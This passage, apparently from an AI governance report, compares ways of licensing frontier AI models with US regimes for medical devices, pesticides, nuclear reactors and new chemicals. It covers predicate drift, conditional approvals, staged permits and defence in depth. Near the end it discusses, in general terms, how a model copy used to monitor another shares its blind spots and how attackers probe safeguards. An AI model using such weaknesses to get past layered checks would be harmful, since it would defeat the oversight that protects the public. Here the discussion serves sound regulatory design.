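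AI-enabled devices seem to fail about as often as other devices, but sooner. In Lee's sample, 3.4% of AI-enabled devices had a recall within a year of clearance, about twice the 1.6% that Maisel found for all devices cleared between 2003 and 2009. After five years the figures were 8.2% and 7.4%. A trial in ordinary use is most likely to catch faults that appear as soon as hospitals start using a product. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data.

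Predicate creep is also happening with AI-enabled devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the predicates of AI-enabled devices cleared in 2024 had a median age of only 2.2 years, and that about a third of those predicates did not use machine learning. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a survey of products for intensive care, describes three products whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

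Products with many uses pose a further problem. Many imaging devices have a general purpose, such as producing images of diagnostic quality. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that companies generally don't give the FDA data on how these devices perform in specific clinical tasks, partly because studying every possible task would be too burdensome. A frontier model can be used for many more tasks than a scanner can.

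### Clearing an AI model by comparison

An AI regulator could copy this route by clearing any model that is no more dangerous than one already released. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI contains a mild version of this. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers need not publish summaries of their safety work for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". They can also skip independent external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the code, comparison reduces the evidence a developer must produce, whereas in a clearance system it would determine whether the model could go on sale.

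There is a good argument for comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one more model with a dangerous capability adds little risk if people can already get that capability cheaply elsewhere. Researchers call this added risk "marginal risk". Refusing such a model would prevent hardly any harm and would deprive its users of the benefits.

The trouble starts when each cleared model becomes the predicate for the next. No test can establish that two models are exactly equal, so the rule needs some tolerance. Suppose that each model may score up to 5% higher than its predecessor on a test of some dangerous task. If the first model scores *D*₀, the *n*th generation after it may score up to

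*D*ₙ = 1.05ⁿ × *D*₀.

After ten generations the limit has risen by about 63%, although no reviewer approved an increase of more than 5%. It doubles after about 14 generations.

Even a 63% rise can understate the increase in danger. If a cyberattack has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a model that completes each step 60% of the time will complete the whole attack about 0.6% of the time. If the success rate on each step grows by 5% per generation, then after ten generations the model will complete each step almost 98% of the time and the whole attack about 80% of the time. A regulator that measured only single steps would record a 63% rise, even though the attack had become about 130 times more likely to succeed.

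Drift would also be much faster for AI models than it is for devices. If each device's predicate is 2.2 years old, ten generations take 22 years. A company that releases a model every three months would get through ten generations in two and a half years, or less if it could use its competitors' models as predicates.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs unnoticed because developers keep comparing new models with recent ones. It adds that developers use different baselines, with some comparing a model with human performance and others with their own last model or a competitor's. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could easily let total risk grow exponentially.

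### Limiting the drift

The simplest fix is to compare every new model with the same reference model. If each may score at most 5% above it, the total increase cannot exceed 5%, however many generations pass. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses an even earlier baseline, the risk in a world without language models.

But a fixed reference loses the main advantage of comparison, which is that it measures what a new release adds to existing risk. Once an equally dangerous model is freely available, a refusal based on an old reference may achieve little. This objection is sound when the earlier model's weights were published, because they can't be withdrawn. If the developer can still switch the earlier model off, its availability is a poor reason to release another one permanently. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a further problem with comparison.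 If developers may include the risk they expect from competitors' future models in the baseline, each can justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

An absolute ceiling avoids this problem because no comparison can justify exceeding it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives a reason to set limits in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to express cyber risk as additional expected harm per year, which would allow such a ceiling. But its numbers are illustrative guesses, and a company refused approval because of them could easily challenge them in court. A ceiling on measured capability would be cruder but easier to enforce. A sensible system could use comparison to decide how much evidence a developer must produce, and the ceiling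 to decide when comparison is no longer enough.

Barring companies from citing withdrawn products as predicates should be the easiest repair. Only about 6% of the devices in Everhart's sample cited a predicate with an open recall, so a ban would have inconvenienced few companies. When an AI model is withdrawn, the regulator should also review the models it cleared by comparison with that one, because they might share its training data, or even have been built from the same weights, and so have the same fault.

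### When there is no predecessor to compare

None of these repairs helps much when a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier one could. If the old model never succeeded at a task, a 5% tolerance on its success rate is still zero, so any success by the new model breaks the limit. That would be a useful warning, but only for tasks that somebody thought to test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that some scenarios, such as humans losing control of an AI system, have no baseline in the ordinary sense.

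Under device law, a device that raises different questions of safety from its predicate fails the comparison. But the Institute of Medicine found that reviewers still declared equivalence in nearly all submissions for devices with new technological features. Reviewers have also let AI software cite predicates that contained no AI.

An AI regulator would need a firmer trigger for a full safety review. It could require one whenever a model succeeds at a listed dangerous task that no released model has managed, even if it succeeds only twice in a hundred attempts. That low success rate might still let anybody carry out a new attack by repeating it until it works. Comparison with released models could still show that the model's other risks had not grown, but the developer would have to produce separate evidence about the new capability.

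## How does pesticide registration weigh risk against benefit?

Under the US pesticide statute, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to weigh gains to some people against harm to others, because the farmer who sprays a pesticide benefits while much of the risk falls on farm workers, neighbours, wildlife and people who eat the crop. A patient who receives a medical device, by contrast, gets its benefits and bears most of its risks. A regulator of AI models would often have to weigh gains and harms to different people, as the EPA does.

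Congress passed the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) in 1947 and largely rewrote it in 1972. Under FIFRA, with a few exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide until the EPA has registered it, so registration is a form of premarket approval.

### "Unreasonable adverse effects"

The main test in the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* is whether a product will work without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", including effects on people. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the EPA decides whether a risk is unreasonable by "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of using the pesticide. A weedkiller that damages some wild plants can pass if it saves farmers enough money. The EPA may not refuse a product because farmers could manage without it.

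Congress largely excluded the risk from pesticide residues on food from this balancing. If residues exceed what a separate food-safety standard allows, the risk counts as unreasonable no matter how useful the pesticide is to farmers.

Although the law requires the EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits, the agency seldom asks for proof that the pesticide works. According to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, companies need to submit such data only for products with public health uses. Presumably this is because farmers will notice if a weedkiller fails, but nobody can see whether a disinfectant has killed the germs. Customers can likewise judge whether an AI model writes good code. But a regulator that doesn't check usefulness has little more than the company's word to rely on when it weighs a model's benefits against a serious risk.

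### Tests, permits and labels

The applicant pays for the safety studies or cites existing ones. For ten years, a company that registers a new active ingredient can stop rivals from relying on its studies. For other studies less than 15 years old, a rival must offer to pay, and an arbitrator can set the price if the two can't agree. The rival's registration does not have to wait for the arbitrator's decision. One company's studies can support another's product because two pesticides can contain the same molecule. AI developers could share the cost of expensive safety research in the same way, but a finding about one model may not hold for another.

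Large outdoor tests of an unregistered pesticide need an experimental use permit. A company can usually test on up to ten acres without one, if it destroys any food crop or feeds it only to experimental animals. To get a permit for a larger test, it must tell the EPA how much pesticide it will use, where, and who will take part. The permit usually lasts a year or two, and the company must send the agency a full report within 180 days after it ends. The 1938 drug law had no such limits, so Merrell could hand out thalidomide widely as an "experiment."

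The EPA is stricter with genetically altered or non-native microbes. A company must notify the agency before certain tests, even small ones, because microbes can multiply. Similar reasoning would justify tighter rules for a trial that gives outsiders a model's weights than for one that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

FIFRA also binds users. The EPA's *Registering Pesticides* explains that they may legally use a pesticide only as its label directs. A farmer who sprays a crop missing from the label breaks pesticide law, whereas Riegel's doctor could inflate a catheter beyond its rated pressure without breaking device law. Farmers may still generally use less than the stated dose, or treat an unlisted pest on a listed crop. The EPA can also restrict more dangerous products to certified applicators and people they supervise.

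The approved label can also protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal law blocks claims that Monsanto failed to warn Roundup users about cancer, according to Law360's *The Moments That Shaped The Monsanto Decision*. Monsanto's owner, Bayer, had faced thousands of these lawsuits (Hickman, 2026, *Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups*).

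### Selling before the data are complete

As scientific requirements grew under the 1972 standard, a company that wanted to sell a copy of an existing pesticide could need studies that the original had never needed. Without them, the EPA had to refuse the copy while the original stayed on sale. In 1978 Congress allowed "conditional registration", which let the EPA register the copy if the company supplied the missing data later, according to the EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration*. Congress also allowed it for new uses of existing pesticides and for new active ingredients.

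The terms are strictest for new ingredients. The EPA can register a pesticide containing one with a study missing only if the company has not had enough time to produce the study since the EPA first required it, so a company cannot put off an established test. The EPA must also find that use in the meantime is in the public interest and will not cause unreasonable adverse effects.

The EPA was bad at checking whether companies met the conditions of their registrations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Pesticides* (2013) that the EPA did not know how many conditional registrations it had granted. Its database could not mark a registration as unconditional once a company had met the conditions, and staff had also used the conditional category for things like label changes. The EPA also had no reliable way to tell whether companies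 had submitted the missing data, so a pesticide could stay on sale for years without it. GAO had first flagged problems with the record-keeping in 1986, according to *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013).

The EPA maintained that products were safe regardless. After an internal review, it said the data companies had submitted gave it no reason to change its risk assessments or label conditions. In 2014 it added that the vast majority of companies had sent in their data. This is some reassurance, but it comes from the agency whose judgement was in question, and we can't tell from the submitted studies what the missing ones would have shown.

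By June 2024 the EPA had an automated system for tracking conditional registrations, and GAO closed its recommendation. The EPA had also stopped granting conditional registrations for new active ingredients, though it still grants them for new products and new uses.

### Reviewing and cancelling a registration

An ordinary registration has no expiry date. The EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years, but the registration continues unless the agency cancels it through a separate procedure. Between reviews, the EPA can order every company that has registered a particular pesticide to supply new data. If a company doesn't show within 90 days that it is taking steps to supply the data, the EPA can move to suspend its registration.

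Under the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, the EPA must consider how cancelling a pesticide's registration would affect farm production and food prices, and it normally has to consult the Secretary of Agriculture before it notifies the company. Cancellation takes effect 30 days after the notice unless the company fixes the problem or someone affected asks for a hearing. The pesticide can usually stay on sale until the hearing is decided. If that would be too dangerous, the EPA can suspend the registration in the meantime, and in an emergency it can do so before hearing from the company.

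When a company misses a condition of a conditional registration, the EPA has to start cancellation, although the agency describes this on its website as something it "may" do. Any hearing must finish within 75 days and deals mainly with whether the company met the condition. Proving that a company missed a condition is much easier for the EPA than proving that a pesticide is harmful, but the agency first has to notice that the data are missing.

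In a full cancellation hearing, the side that wants cancellation must present its case first, but the side defending the registration has the ultimate burden of persuasion, according to *The Hearings* in the eCFR, the online federal regulations. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company should lose. In practice, delay helps the company because it can usually keep selling while the EPA builds a case.

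### Dicamba

The weedkiller dicamba has tested most of these rules. Farmers have used it since the 1960s, but mainly before planting because it can evaporate and drift onto other fields. In 2016 the EPA approved a less volatile version for spraying over soybeans and cotton that Monsanto had genetically modified to survive it. Farmers wanted it because pigweed had become resistant to glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup. But dicamba could still drift and damage unmodified crops nearby, as Bloomberg Government's *EPA Allows Farmers to Resume Using Contested Dicamba Weedkiller* (2026) notes.

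The National Agricultural Law Center counts four approvals of this "over-the-top" use, all of them conditional.

| Approved | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The approval expired after two years, before a court could rule on a challenge |
| 2018 | A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck it down in June 2020 because the EPA had not shown that there would be no unreasonable adverse effects |
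| 2020 | A federal court in Arizona struck it down in February 2024 because the EPA had not followed FIFRA's procedures |
| 2026 | The approval expires on February 6, 2028; environmental groups have challenged it in the Ninth Circuit |

Farmers could keep using dicamba for weeks or months after a court had struck down its approval. FIFRA lets the EPA permit the sale and use of existing stocks after it cancels a registration. The 2020 ruling came in the middle of the growing season, after farmers had bought seed designed for use with dicamba, and the agency let them spray what they already had until the end of July. After the 2024 ruling, it again let dealers sell and farmers use stocks that manufacturers had already released. That is why AgWeb's *EPA Reinstates Dicamba for 2026 Registration in Cotton and Soybeans* treats 2024 as the last season in which farmers could use it, although no approval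 was in force.

The EPA first proposed to make the latest dicamba approval unconditional, but in February 2026 it limited the approval to two years. Farmers may spray at most twice a year, never from the air, and only when the wind is between 3 and 10 miles per hour and the forecast is below 95°F. They must leave a 240-foot buffer. Only certified applicators with dicamba training may spray, and they must record every application, according to K-State Agronomy's *EPA Approves Dicamba Over-the-Top Applications Through 2027*.

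A label this detailed protects neighbours only if farmers follow it. In its 2020 ruling, the Ninth Circuit faulted the EPA for ignoring evidence that many would not.

The balancing test also gives an advantage to whoever can supply the facts. EPA (2026) announced the approval as a response to "the strong advocacy" of cotton and soybean farmers. *Documents* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, an advocacy group that sued for the agency's records, reports that the EPA had offered Bayer a range of possible restrictions and that the ones Bayer chose in May 2025 closely resembled the final terms. Regulators have to talk to applicants, who know their products best. But the public, including the neighbours whose crops were at risk, could comment on the proposed restrictions only after the EPA had drafted them.

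### Temporary and renewable permission for AI models

Conditional registration would suit AI because the tests keep changing. If a regulator adopted a new test of cyberattack skills a month before a company planned to release a model, it could allow the release and give the company 60 days to run the test. As with new pesticide ingredients, the company could not use this option to delay a test that already existed. The regulator could also require the new test for comparable models already on sale, so that the company was not held to a stricter standard than its competitors.

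Permission should end on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. When the EPA lost track of the conditions it had attached to pesticide approvals, the products stayed on sale, but dicamba's approval will end in February 2028 without any action by the agency. An AI company whose permission expired in the same way would have good reason to supply its data on time, even to a disorganised regulator.

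The drawback is that a slow regulator could force a good model off the market. Businesses that had built products on the model would then be in the same position as the farmers who had bought dicamba-resistant seed. A short wind-down period, like the EPA's allowance for existing stocks, would help them, provided the model had not proved dangerous.

A review every 15 years would come too late for a model that its developer replaces within months. Yearly renewal would be more sensible, with an immediate review if anyone discovers a dangerous new capability. Neither renewal nor review would achieve much once the developer had published the weights. Very short approvals would make it hard for courts to check the regulator's work. The 2016 dicamba approval expired after two years without a court ruling, and a six-month approval would be even less likely to get one.

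### Permission for named uses

A pesticide label lists the crops and places where people may use the product. The EPA can estimate doses, acreage and exposure for each, and uses outside the list are generally illegal. A narrow AI product, such as software that reads X-rays, could have a similar label, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and banning the unlisted ones would destroy much of its value. The regulator could list forbidden uses instead, but then an unforeseen harmful use would be legal until the regulator added it.

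Restrictions on who may use a product carry over better to AI. A regulator could reserve a model's strongest hacking abilities for vetted security teams, much as the EPA reserves some pesticides for certified applicators. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce such a rule more easily than the EPA, which would have to watch every field. But the developer still can't always tell good uses from bad, because a request to find a flaw in a program may look the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it.

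Weighing costs against benefits also becomes unreliable without a known set of uses. A hypothetical model could bring $5 billion a year in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. It would pass if the yearly chance of disaster were one in 1,000, because the expected cost would be $1 billion a year, but fail if the chance were one in 100, which would raise the expected cost to $10 billion. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so a reviewer could justify either decision.

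FIFRA's separate standard for food residues offers a partial solution. An AI law could let the regulator weigh ordinary harms, such as bad advice or spam, against a model's benefits, but set a fixed limit on the model's ability to help cause mass casualties, however large the economic gains its developer promises.

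## What does a nuclear licence require before a reactor runs?

The US Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that a reactor gives "adequate protection" to public health and safety, regardless of the economic benefit or the country's need for electricity.

Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing reactor fuel in 1946, then let private companies into the industry in 1954 under strict licensing. An applicant bears the burden of proof and must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "reasonable assurance", not certainty, of adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) that this standard allows some risk. The Atomic Energy Act does not specify how much, so the NRC has to decide which safety measures a plant needs.

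### Permission to build and permission to run

The traditional route has two steps. A company first gets a construction permit, which does not require a complete design. The company can leave some safety questions open if it has a research programme that should answer them before the plant is finished. It then submits the final design and applies for an operating licence, which it needs before it can run the reactor.

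In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a challenge by three unions to the construction permit for Fermi 1, a nuclear plant in Michigan. The unions argued that regulators would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent heavily on the plant. The Court upheld the permit because the company was building at its own risk and the regulator could not take its investment into account. The plant later got its operating licence. Part of its core melted in 1966, without a dangerous release of radiation.

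Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation but requires them to settle much more of the design in advance. The licence lists the tests the finished plant must pass, and the NRC checks the results before the company loads fuel. A combined licence makes a late refusal less likely but design changes harder. The NRC now thinks some of the changes it had to review during construction of the Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors in Georgia "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

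### Hearings, outside experts and inspectors

The NRC must hold a hearing on every construction permit for a power reactor, even if nobody objects. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (NRC, 2026) dropped a list of environmental findings that the presiding official used to make at these hearings. The NRC can now hold the hearings earlier, so that they don't delay the licence.

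Opponents can also ask for a contested hearing on specific objections. These hearings often took years, partly because they waited for NRC staff to finish their technical review. Under a rule completed in October 2026, a hearing starts soon after the NRC accepts an objection for argument (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). The agency aims to finish most hearings within about a year. Opponents may therefore have to argue their case before they have seen the staff's full analysis.

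The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, also advises the NRC. A November 2026 rule focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The FDA uses its advisory panels similarly.

Oversight continues after the reactor starts. The NRC stations resident inspectors at operating plants, where they watch the operators, read maintenance records and check equipment. They can catch problems that a design review would miss, such as a backup pump that nobody has maintained. The NRC can also suspend or revoke a licence.

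### When the NRC may consider cost

The 1987 case concerned "backfits", changes the NRC orders at a plant it has already licensed. A rule the NRC adopted in 1985 required it to weigh costs against benefits before ordering most backfits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the agency could never consider cost.

The court ruled that the NRC must ignore cost when it decides what adequate protection requires and when it applies that standard to a particular plant. The Act mentions only health and safety on this point, and Congress has asked for a cost-benefit test when it wanted one. The court also endorsed a 1973 decision by the NRC's predecessor that a nuclear plant is "no safer because it is needed". But the Act separately allows the NRC to demand more than adequate protection. Since the agency need not use that power at all, it may consider cost when deciding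 whether to use it.

If the NRC decides that adequate protection requires a second backup generator, every plant must have one, even if the expense forces some to close. But when plants are already adequately safe and a third generator would make them safer, the NRC can consider whether it is worth the money.

The court threw out the 1985 rule because it was vague enough to let cost influence the basic standard. The NRC rewrote it, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989). Today, unless a plant needs an improvement for adequate protection or to comply with existing rules, the NRC can order it only after finding that it would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost.

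This division is less firm than it looks. An agency that cannot openly consider cost may still hesitate to call an expensive measure necessary. One of the three judges declined to join the court's discussion of adequate protection because neither side had disputed that point. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Those benefits cannot justify inadequate protection under the court's reading of the Act, but they could influence what the NRC accepts as adequate.

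An AI law that set a fixed limit on mass-casualty risks, as pesticide law does for food residues, could likewise let the regulator require further safeguards only if they were worth their cost. The law would need to define the limit more precisely than "adequate", or the regulator could relax it without admitting it.

### Accidents too rare to count

The NRC cannot rely on operating history to establish how often a reactor design suffers core damage. To be 95% confident that the rate is below once in 10,000 years of operation, it would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, which would take a fleet of 100 reactors three centuries.

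Engineers therefore estimate the risk from smaller failures that they can count, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, trace what would have to go wrong next, and estimate the probability of each step. In a made-up example, a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. Its backup generators fail to start one time in 200, and the crew fails to restore power before the core overheats one time in ten. The frequency of this accident is

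1/20 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 1/40,000 per year.

Adding up all such sequences gives the plant's core damage frequency. If the total is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, 100 reactors, roughly the size of the US fleet, would have an average of one core-damage event a century:

100 × 1/10,000 = 1/100 per year.

The chance of at least one event in a century would be about 63%. Such an event might not harm anyone outside the plant. Much of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. Engineers therefore estimate the frequency of a large release separately.

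Multiplying the failure probabilities can badly understate the risk if failures have a common cause. Suppose a plant has two generators and each fails one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the generators will fail together one time in 2,500. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood, they will fail together about one time in 430. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

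Because a risk assessment can miss possible accidents, regulators also require several layers of protection, known as "defence in depth". Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and its pipes contain the coolant, and a containment building surrounds them. Emergency plans protect people nearby if all of these fail. The layers are useful even in an accident nobody predicted, provided that a single event doesn't disable them all.

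The Union of Concerned Scientists also complained in 1987 that the NRC relied too much on probabilistic risk assessment, but the court did not rule on that complaint. The NRC has since given these assessments a larger role. They are part of how designs are evaluated under Part 53, a new optional set of licensing rules, as Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains. In July 2026 the NRC also proposed letting plant owners use their risk estimates to show that a change needs no prior approval. Owners would still have to consider defence in depth and safety margins, which is sensible because the estimates are least reliable for accidents that nobody has thought of.

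### What a review costs and how long it takes

Nuclear reviews take far more staff time than medical device reviews. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) put the average combined licence review at 89,261 staff hours, about 43 times the FDA's average for approving a device. At the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, that review costs roughly $33 million, including about $5 million for contractors. Certifying a standard design, which several plants can then use, took an average of 179,395 hours, or about $57 million at the same rate. Companies developing advanced reactors have been eligible for a lower hourly rate since October 2025.

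Producing the evidence costs much more than reviewing it. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said in a Business Wire statement that it spent over $500 million and 2 million labour hours on the information for its application. But a designer would have to do some of this work even without a regulator. In *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), the NRC responded to an $800 million estimate for licensing another design by pointing out that most of the money would go on developing and testing the reactor.

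NRC staff took 42 months to review NuScale's design, finishing in August 2020. Recent reviews have been faster. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, and the Commission authorised the construction permit in March 2026. That was three months after a revised target but five months before the original one, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. In September the NRC approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review. In November a Texas project received the year's third permit for an advanced reactor. All three companies may build their reactors but not yet run them.

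### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Trump's order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), told the NRC to decide applications to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months. That period starts with the first required step and stops only for failures by the applicant. The NRC must decide applications to keep an existing reactor running within a year.

If the NRC misses a deadline, a cap limits the hourly fees it can collect, but the company still does not get its licence. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA missed its deadline. A fee cap is the safer way to pressure a slow regulator, though it could encourage hasty approvals or leave the agency short of money for difficult reviews.

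The order also gave the NRC until November 23, 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations, and the agency has completed several parts. Part 53, which works for any type of reactor, took effect on April 29, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. NRC officials expect it to shorten reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying, NEI Magazine reported. In October the agency finalised a rule on using test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. Applicants must identify any differences from the tested reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

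The largest piece, at 553 pages, was still a proposal in July. Its changes would include letting companies start more work before they have a permit and focusing safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". NRC chairman Ho Nieh said then that the Commission would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, which would miss the order's deadline. A companion proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" but leave the existing dose limits in place, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

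### Did licensing hold nuclear power back?

In his order, Trump blamed the NRC for the industry's decline. He noted that companies completed 133 civilian reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without regard for the cost, and that its hourly fees rewarded slow reviews.

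The other view is that reactors cost too much to build. The NRC completed combined licence reviews for eight sites, but companies began building new reactors at only two. They finished the pair at Vogtle for more than $30 billion, and in 2017 abandoned two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion. The average fee for a combined licence review is about 0.1% of Vogtle's cost. NuScale also won NRC approval for its design, but its cost targets had risen by then, as Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* reported, and its first planned plant was cancelled in 2023.

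But regulation also affects construction costs. In the 1980s GAO found that NRC staff had pressed utilities to make changes without analysing the costs and benefits, and that the changes had not always made plants safer. Redesigning a half-built plant is expensive, and the owner pays interest on its loans while work is stopped. Some companies may also have decided not to apply.

The eight sites are strong evidence that getting a licence was not the main obstacle for the companies that applied, but they don't show how much cheaper the plants would have been under different safety rules. Anyone who cites nuclear power as a warning about AI licensing should therefore consider the changes a regulator might demand halfway through a project, as well as fees and review times.

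### Permission in stages for AI

An AI regulator could require permission before a company trains a model, before its staff use it and before the public gets it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how the requirements for training and public release might develop. Companies would initially notify the government of very large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval. Regulators could later use independent tests to decide whether to allow a release.

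| AI stage | Closest nuclear stage | What the developer could show |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Construction permit | Protection against theft, a testing plan, and results that would make it pause training |
| Before internal use | Loading fuel and running at low power | Test results, limits on what the model can access, and monitoring |
| Before release | Running at full power | Experience from internal use, and safeguards against misuse by outsiders |

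The construction permit is a useful template for the first stage because it lets a company start with some safety questions unanswered. A developer can't test a model before it exists, but it can commit to tests and explain what it will do if the model fails them. The law should also follow the 1961 ruling and forbid the regulator to consider how much was spent on training. Otherwise a company that had spent billions of dollars could argue that refusing approval would waste too much money.

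The comparison with AI fails in one important respect, because a half-trained model may already have dangerous abilities and could be stolen, whereas a half-built reactor contains no fuel and cannot melt down. An AI regulator would therefore need to check security before training and test the model during it. It would also need to decide separately whether to allow internal use, because a model can do harm inside the company before release.

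Deciding which training runs need permission is difficult too. Belfield would require it for runs above a set amount of computation, initially 10²⁶ operations, because regulators can measure this in advance. He accepts that the threshold would work less well if developers found more efficient training methods. Nuclear regulators don't have this problem, because power reactors need fuel and can't be built unintentionally.

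Staged reviews of AI models would have to be much quicker than nuclear ones. A regulator would need about 200 full-time reviewers to spend 89,000 hours on one model within three months. Resident inspectors could reduce the work at each stage. An inspector based at an AI company could follow training, see test results as they arrived and check that staff were using a model within the agreed limits. But the company would have to trust the inspector with valuable secrets, and an inspector who spent years there might become too sympathetic to it.

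The rule on demonstration reactors suggests how one stage could inform the next. A developer could cite its internal use of a model as evidence for release, if it explained how public use would differ. For example, employees may rarely try to misuse a model, but some members of the public certainly will.

### Risk estimates without failure rates

Probabilistic risk assessment is much harder to apply to AI. Reactor engineers know the physics of an overheating core, and pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to estimate their failure rates. An AI model has no comparable parts. Researchers can count how often it gives a dangerous answer in a test, but that rate may change when users phrase requests differently or give the model new tools. Some users will search for requests that produce dangerous answers.

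Common-cause failures are also a bigger problem, because every copy of a model has the same weights and a trick that works on one copy will often work on the others. Suppose a developer uses a second copy to check the first one's answers, and each copy misses one dangerous request in 100. If the misses were independent, only one in 10,000 would get past both. If the copies always missed the same requests, one in 100 would still get through.

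Defence in depth is still worth copying, but the layers should be as different as possible. A developer could train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its answers with separately built software and limit its riskiest abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. A regulator should test these layers together by having skilled attackers try to get past all of them. It should not multiply the layers' separate failure rates unless the developer can show that they fail independently.

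Nuclear plants have recorded faults for decades, including many that hurt nobody, and reactor failure rates come from those records. An AI regulator could require developers to report how often each safeguard failed and how often another safeguard caught the problem. Those reports would gradually improve the estimates for safeguards that developers reuse, though a new model could fail in ways its predecessors never did.

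## What changed when US chemical notices became approvals?

Congress replaced premarket notification with premarket approval for new drugs in 1962 and for new industrial chemicals in 2016. The 2016 change allows a fairly direct comparison of the two models, because the EPA reviewed the same kind of product under the same 90-day deadline before and after it.

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers solvents, plastics, coatings and most other chemicals, but not pesticides, food, drugs or cosmetics. It required a company to send the EPA a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency did nothing in that time, the company could begin production.

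### Needing evidence to get evidence

A notice had to describe the chemical, how the company would make it, the expected volume and uses, and how people might be exposed. The company had to include any test results it already had but did not have to run new tests. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) explains that testing could take over a year and some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. A company that tested its chemical also risked giving the EPA a reason to object.

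The EPA could demand tests or restrict a chemical only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that the company would make it in large quantities with substantial exposure. A lack of data was not enough, so if nobody had tested a chemical and the company planned to make only a little of it, the EPA needed some evidence of danger before it could demand tests. GAO told Congress in 2009 that the EPA did not often use its power to obtain more information.

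Even the volume figures were only the company's estimates. After the review, the company could make far more of the chemical, or sell it for other uses, without telling the EPA. The agency could prevent this by issuing a rule that required another notice for significant new uses, but it did so for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

To assess a new chemical, EPA scientists mostly looked for tested chemicals with a similar molecular structure and used models to predict how toxic the new one would be. About 20% of notices went on to a full review. The EPA believed that its models raised false alarms more often than they missed hazards, but it had not validated their overall accuracy for regulatory use. In 2001 the manufacturer PPG Industries checked the predictions for some polymers and found them highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for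 effects on algae.

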